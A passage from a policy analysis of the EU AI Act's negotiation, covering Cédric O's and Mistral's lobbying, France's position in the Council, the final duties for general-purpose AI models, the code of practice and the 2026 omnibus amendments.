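The limits on O's contacts matter more for the French position. They covered ministries, ministers and ministerial staff, but not the president or the EU institutions, so he could dine with Macron or talk to the Commission without breaking them. Lobbying Bruno Le Maire's economy ministry for Mistral would have broken them, though no public document records such an approach. His seat on Borne's committee is hard to classify, because the government had invited him to give advice. The HATVP restated similar limits in its *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023), which allowed him to join the board of the consultancy Artefact. Two days after that decision, France opposed binding rules in the Council.

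### The accusation in the Senate and the HATVP's file

O's Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million, a figure Corporate Europe Observatory repeats. Unless he had sold them, that was only their value on paper. Mistral has since reached a valuation of $24 billion, according to Euronext's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, so any shares he kept are probably worth far more.

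On 20 December 2023, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O of having influenced the French position, tried to weaken the AI Act and acted as the best advocate of the American giants, according to the official record (Sénat, 2023). She asked how he could advise the government while defending his own interests. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, answered that the HATVP was responsible for preventing conflicts of interest among former ministers. He denied that private interests had dictated France's position, and said the government had listened to all sides and followed only the general interest. Morin-Desailly then added that O had never declared Mistral to the HATVP, and the exchange ended without a reply from Barrot on that point.

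By June 2024 the HATVP had opened a file on O, which it confirmed to the French news site Electron Libre for *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*. No outcome is publicly known. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) approved a further position for him on the board of the digital services company Solocal, and its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) approved his leadership of his education company, both with the usual limits on contacts. Neither opinion mentions Mistral, and neither clears him of the accusation, because each covers only the job he had asked about.

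Deputies returned to the case on 18 February 2026, when the HATVP's president, Jean Maïa, appeared before them for reappointment. Philippe Latombe, who sits with Barrot's party, MoDem, described a former digital minister who had become a shareholder, adviser and lobbyist for a well-known French AI company, but did not name O. He said some of the HATVP's decisions might have seemed too permissive. Maïa replied that the authority forbids fewer than 10% of moves to the private sector and allows 75% with conditions, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026). He said this case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its conditions, and that a new inspection plan was meant to strengthen its ability to do so. He did not say whether O had broken any conditions.

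### The Microsoft partnership

In February 2024, with the AI Act nearly finished, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. This embarrassed people who had defended Mistral as a route to European independence. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that many people involved in the AI Act had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, while Mistral did the "dirty work" for them. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

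Mistral and Microsoft were already talking while Mistral lobbied. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying the deal took "some months of work". Mistral therefore had an undisclosed commercial interest that politicians would have wanted to know about.

That is not enough to show that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and €15 million was small beside the €105 million it had raised in its first weeks. Microsoft also took a different position in a paper of 13 October 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. It asked legislators to focus "only on the most capable category of models", which would have kept rules for the models of its partner OpenAI while exempting Mistral's. Google wanted negotiators to reject the top tier altogether, which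 was closer to what France demanded in November. Microsoft may have welcomed Mistral's campaign, but nobody has produced evidence that Microsoft directed it.

### Did the lobbying change the French position?

Access is the best-documented part of the case that the companies influenced policy. Mistral and Aleph Alpha could reach heads of government, which few companies of their size can do, and critics of the industry had much less access. In 2023, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests. But governments also invite companies whose plans they already like, which could explain both Borne's committee and the Meseberg retreat.

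In November 2023 France was partly returning to the position it had backed in December 2022, four months before Mistral existed, which did not regulate foundation models. The timing looks suspicious at first because France hardened its line within months of Mistral's founding, but Article 28b was just as new.

The non-paper's case for regulating applications closely resembles Aleph Alpha's papers and O's arguments, but similar wording proves even less. Microsoft had asked the Commission for the same thing in March 2023, before Mistral existed, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and OpenAI had done so even earlier, just before the release of ChatGPT. All of them could have taken the idea from the Commission's 2021 proposal.

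The lobbying also fit an existing industrial policy. O had helped shape that policy as Macron's adviser and then as minister, so he had little need to persuade his former colleagues in 2023. Italy is another reason to doubt that Mistral was decisive, because it took the same position without a national champion of similar prominence.

Industrial policy alone does not easily explain why the French government rejected even Spain's proposed tiers, which were lenient towards small developers. The government had to believe either that Mistral would soon outgrow the lowest tier or that any regulation of models was wrong in principle. O and Mensch were well placed to encourage both beliefs, and their lobbying most plausibly made a difference by doing so, though the evidence is circumstantial.

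The lobbying probably hardened a policy that the French government already favoured. There is no evidence that France would have accepted binding duties if Mistral had stayed silent. Mistral's existence may have mattered more than its founders' lobbying, because the government would have had much less reason to risk the whole law over foundation models without a French developer to protect.

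## How the standoff was settled and what each side obtained

The final trilogue opened on the afternoon of 6 December 2023 with the dispute over foundation models unresolved. The negotiators could work from the Commission's compromise text of 19 November, which kept two tiers but set only a voluntary code for the upper one. Shortly before the talks, Brando Benifei said that Parliament and the Council still disagreed about "safety verification requirements for the most powerful models", according to *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023).

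The negotiators resolved the dispute in the first session, which lasted 22 hours. By early Thursday they had provisionally agreed that the Commission would keep a list of models posing a systemic risk, and that providers of general-purpose AI would publish detailed summaries of their training content, as IAPP (2023) reported. The talks then stalled over police use of AI, especially facial recognition in public places. The negotiators adjourned, resumed on the morning of Friday 8 December and finished late that day.

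The result was close to Parliament's offer of 27 November, with minimum legal requirements for nearly all providers and binding duties for the most powerful models. That week, France was also leading the governments demanding a broad exemption for military and defence uses. The final Act does exclude systems used only for those purposes, but it is not known whether this made France more willing to compromise on models.

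### From Toulouse to the ambassadors' vote

The provisional December agreement still needed approval from the governments and Parliament. On 11 December President Macron told an audience in Toulouse that the rules were "not a good idea". According to Brussels Signal, he warned that Europe might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", and that it would have to look at the rules again if it lost leading companies as a result. French media read the speech as an attack on Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had championed the law.

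Belgium took over the Council presidency in January and circulated the final text. Several governments asked for clarification on open-source models, exemptions and starting dates, and some wanted a smaller mandate for the AI Office. According to Mangin's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, France and Germany wanted to return to the issue of general-purpose AI. France was also worried about copyright, because a detailed summary of training data might reveal what a developer regarded as a trade secret.

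Germany gave way first. On 30 January Volker Wissing, the FDP digital minister, announced that Berlin would support what he called "an acceptable compromise". His party dropped its objections, and he said he had obtained improvements for small and medium-sized companies (Mangin, *Artificial intelligence*). Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU: Member states unanimously approve AI Act*, instead attributes the change to Wissing's isolation within the coalition. This is plausible because the economics and justice ministries had shared the lead on the AI Act, so Wissing was holding up a text that other ministers, including his party colleague Marco Buschmann, had negotiated.

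Wissing had still been able to hinder the law because German governments normally abstain in the Council when the coalition partners cannot agree, and an abstention counts against a law.

### Why France could not block the law alone

According to Eurostat, Germany had 18.8% of the EU's population in January 2023, France 15.2% and Italy 13.1%. Together they exceeded the 35% needed for a blocking minority, but they were one country short of the four it also required. Thirteen states of any size could also have blocked the law, by leaving fewer than 15 in favour.

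Austria could have filled the gap. It had doubts about the agreement, though the statement it sent to the other governments concerned data protection. The table shows how the numbers changed once Germany left.

| Governments refusing support | Number of states | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 3 | 47% | No, one state short |
| France, Germany, Italy, Austria | 4 | 49% | Yes |
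| France, Italy | 2 | 28% | No |
| France, Italy, Austria | 3 | 30% | No |
| France, Italy, Austria, Romania | 4 | 34.6% | No, just short |

Without Germany, France had to keep Italy, win over Austria and, within three days, find other countries with almost 5% of the EU's population. Romania, the EU's sixth-largest country, would not quite have been enough. France would have needed Poland, Spain (which had just brokered the deal) or at least two smaller countries.

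On 2 February the ambassadors in Coreper approved the agreement unanimously. France came to support it after obtaining regular updates to the systemic risk threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes a law's articles. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* quotes the French economy ministry as saying its position had become favourable "because we have been heard".

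### The final rules for models

The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model". Article 53 gives the provider of every such model four main duties. It must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, give downstream companies the information they need to understand the model and comply with the law, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. A recruitment firm that builds on GPT-4 therefore has a legal basis for demanding information from OpenAI, which it would not have had under the non-paper.

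Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, because publishing a model's parameters doesn't make it less dangerous.

The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as systemic risks, using criteria such as their capabilities and number of users.

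As a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). Mistral's first model, with seven billion parameters, would have reached the threshold of 10^25 operations only after training on about 240 trillion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion for its Llama 3.1 models in 2024.

Providers of models above the threshold must test them, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. Until European technical standards exist, providers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice. Signing a code is optional, but providers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

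The table sets the Act beside Parliament's text of June 2023 and the non-paper.

| | Parliament's text | Non-paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | Reduce risks, examine training data, reach suitable levels of performance and security | Publish a model card | Transparency and copyright duties for most models; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most powerful |
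| Tiers | None | None | Two, with a presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
| Documentation | Technical file, entry in an EU database, summary of copyrighted training data | Model card, with contents left to developers' best practices | Technical file, information for downstream companies, public summary of training content |
| Supervision | National authorities, with an AI Office monitoring | A body that checks cards and publishes suspected breaches | The Commission, through the AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models |
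| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | None at first | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Surprisingly, the final maximum fine is higher than the one Parliament had asked for.

### Three verdicts on the deal

The French ministry's claim to have been heard is the weakest of the three. In October, Spain had already provided for updates to the threshold, and Parliament had offered criteria that could change with the technology, so France obtained something that nobody opposed. The definition of systemic risk did not change. The recital on business secrecy mattered more to Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had objected to disclosing business secrets. However, a recital only guides how courts and officials read the articles.

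Open Future, a think tank that works on open access to digital resources, came to the opposite conclusion in *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), writing that France backed down on both remaining points. France had considered the duty to summarise training data too broad and the threshold too low, but both stayed in the text. Open Future's account is accurate for the last weeks, but by then the heaviest general duties in Parliament's text were already gone.

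Corporate Europe Observatory judged from those duties that the large technology companies had won a major victory. It points out that negotiators deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights, and left only transparency rules for models below the threshold. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha credited "significant improvements on the finish line". The German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (2024) attributes the "limited" obligations partly to the German government's advocacy.

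Spain's October tiers are a better baseline than Parliament's June text for measuring what the November revolt achieved, because Parliament had already given up its uniform list in October. The Act leaves out the standard tests and red-teaming that Spain's proposal included for ordinary models, and the regular independent audits it included for the most powerful ones. The Act also drops Spain's separate tier for widely used systems, but keeps user numbers as a criterion for designating a model.

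The three governments obtained lighter duties in both tiers, which benefited companies the size of Mistral. They lost on their paper's central principle, that the law should regulate applications and leave models to self-regulation. Parliament obtained enforceable duties for the models themselves, which are harder to add to a law later than reductions in those duties.

### The code of practice and Mistral's position

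Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025.

The Commission published the code of practice three weeks before that date. Independent experts had drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose a systemic risk. Signatories to that last chapter commit, with some exceptions, to having outside evaluators test their most powerful models, which restored part of what the Act had left out. Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, led Parliament's working group on the law. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, they welcomed the code as a compromise and a "necessary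 first layer of protection". It was still unclear then whether the major providers would sign.

Mistral signed the code, as did Aleph Alpha, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral still did not support the law. Earlier that July it had joined other European companies in asking the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. Signing was also a smaller concession than it looks, because the Act's duties bind Mistral anyway and the code is the easiest way to show compliance.

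It is less certain whether Mistral has crossed the 10^25 threshold. Its Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters and would have reached the threshold after about 13.6 trillion training tokens. Mistral did not disclose how many it used, but 15 trillion, the number Meta used for models released the same month, would have put it slightly over. The model was therefore probably close to the threshold and may well have passed it, less than six months after France accepted the deal. This supports the suspicion that France opposed the upper tier because it expected Mistral to reach it. It also makes Corporate Europe Observatory's March 2024 remark that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold look outdated.

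The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. It can also order them to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, withdraw a model from the market. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. After four months, it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use its enforcement powers, particularly against a European company.

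### The 2026 omnibus and the French abstentions

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through an "omnibus", a single law that changes several others. McNamara (2026), in *Ireland's digital moment*, describes the trigger as a practical crisis, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late. Renew had been among the groups that criticised a leaked draft, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan*. But in January 2026 McNamara became co-rapporteur alongside Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative from the European People's Party (EPP). Tudorache had held the same role in 2023.

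Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Act Omnibus* that the groups soon disagreed about the powers of the AI Office and in March considered splitting the vote in two. Parliament nevertheless adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. In *EPP stalls AI omnibus negotiations with far right*, Greens/EFA later accused the EPP and "part of Renew" of putting industry's wish for exemptions above everything else. The Greens were political rivals in the middle of a negotiation, but Renew's own statements partly support their accusation.

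Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, took machinery out of the Act's scope and banned "nudifiers", which create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. McNamara said he was relieved that the deal simplified the rules "while maintaining protections". *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to "nudifiers"* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) reports that Svenja Hahn, still Renew's negotiator in the internal market committee, had wanted to treat more sectors the way the deal treats machinery but could not get the member states to agree.

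Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Among Renew's members, 57 voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Szczepanski reports in *AI Omnibus: A Vote Less Consensus-Driven Than It Seems* (2026) that the group's French delegation largely abstained. At first glance, these abstentions resemble the split of 2023.

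The French members' reasons for abstaining are unclear, and the possible ones conflict. They may have thought the omnibus did too little. According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, Renew said in the debate that the simplification did not go far enough. But that does not explain why the French abstained when most colleagues with the same complaint voted in favour.

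They may equally have thought it did too much, or went too fast. The European affairs committee of the French Senate (2026) criticised the haste and the missing impact assessment, and warned that the digital industry might dictate the rules. French Socialists also largely withheld their support, and only seven of the 73 French members who voted, across all groups, were in favour. Something specific to French politics therefore probably mattered, though many of the other 66 were far-right members, whose groups mostly abstained.

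The comparison with 2023 is also weak because the omnibus mainly concerned high-risk uses, which France had been willing to regulate then, rather than the basic duties for models. The abstentions had no effect on the result, because only votes for and against count in this kind of parliamentary vote. The Council adopted the omnibus on 29 June.

Renew's public line has since moved further towards deregulation. Before a leaders' meeting on AI in November 2026, its Portuguese member João Cotrim de Figueiredo urged the EU to simplify its laws further and said, "We cannot regulate our way up the AI ladder." Renew Europe's *Beating AI defeatism* (2026) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5%, against 78% for America. The group complained specifically about data protection and state aid rules, which had kept two companies from training a model on a public supercomputer, but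 it did not ask for the duties on general-purpose models to be removed.
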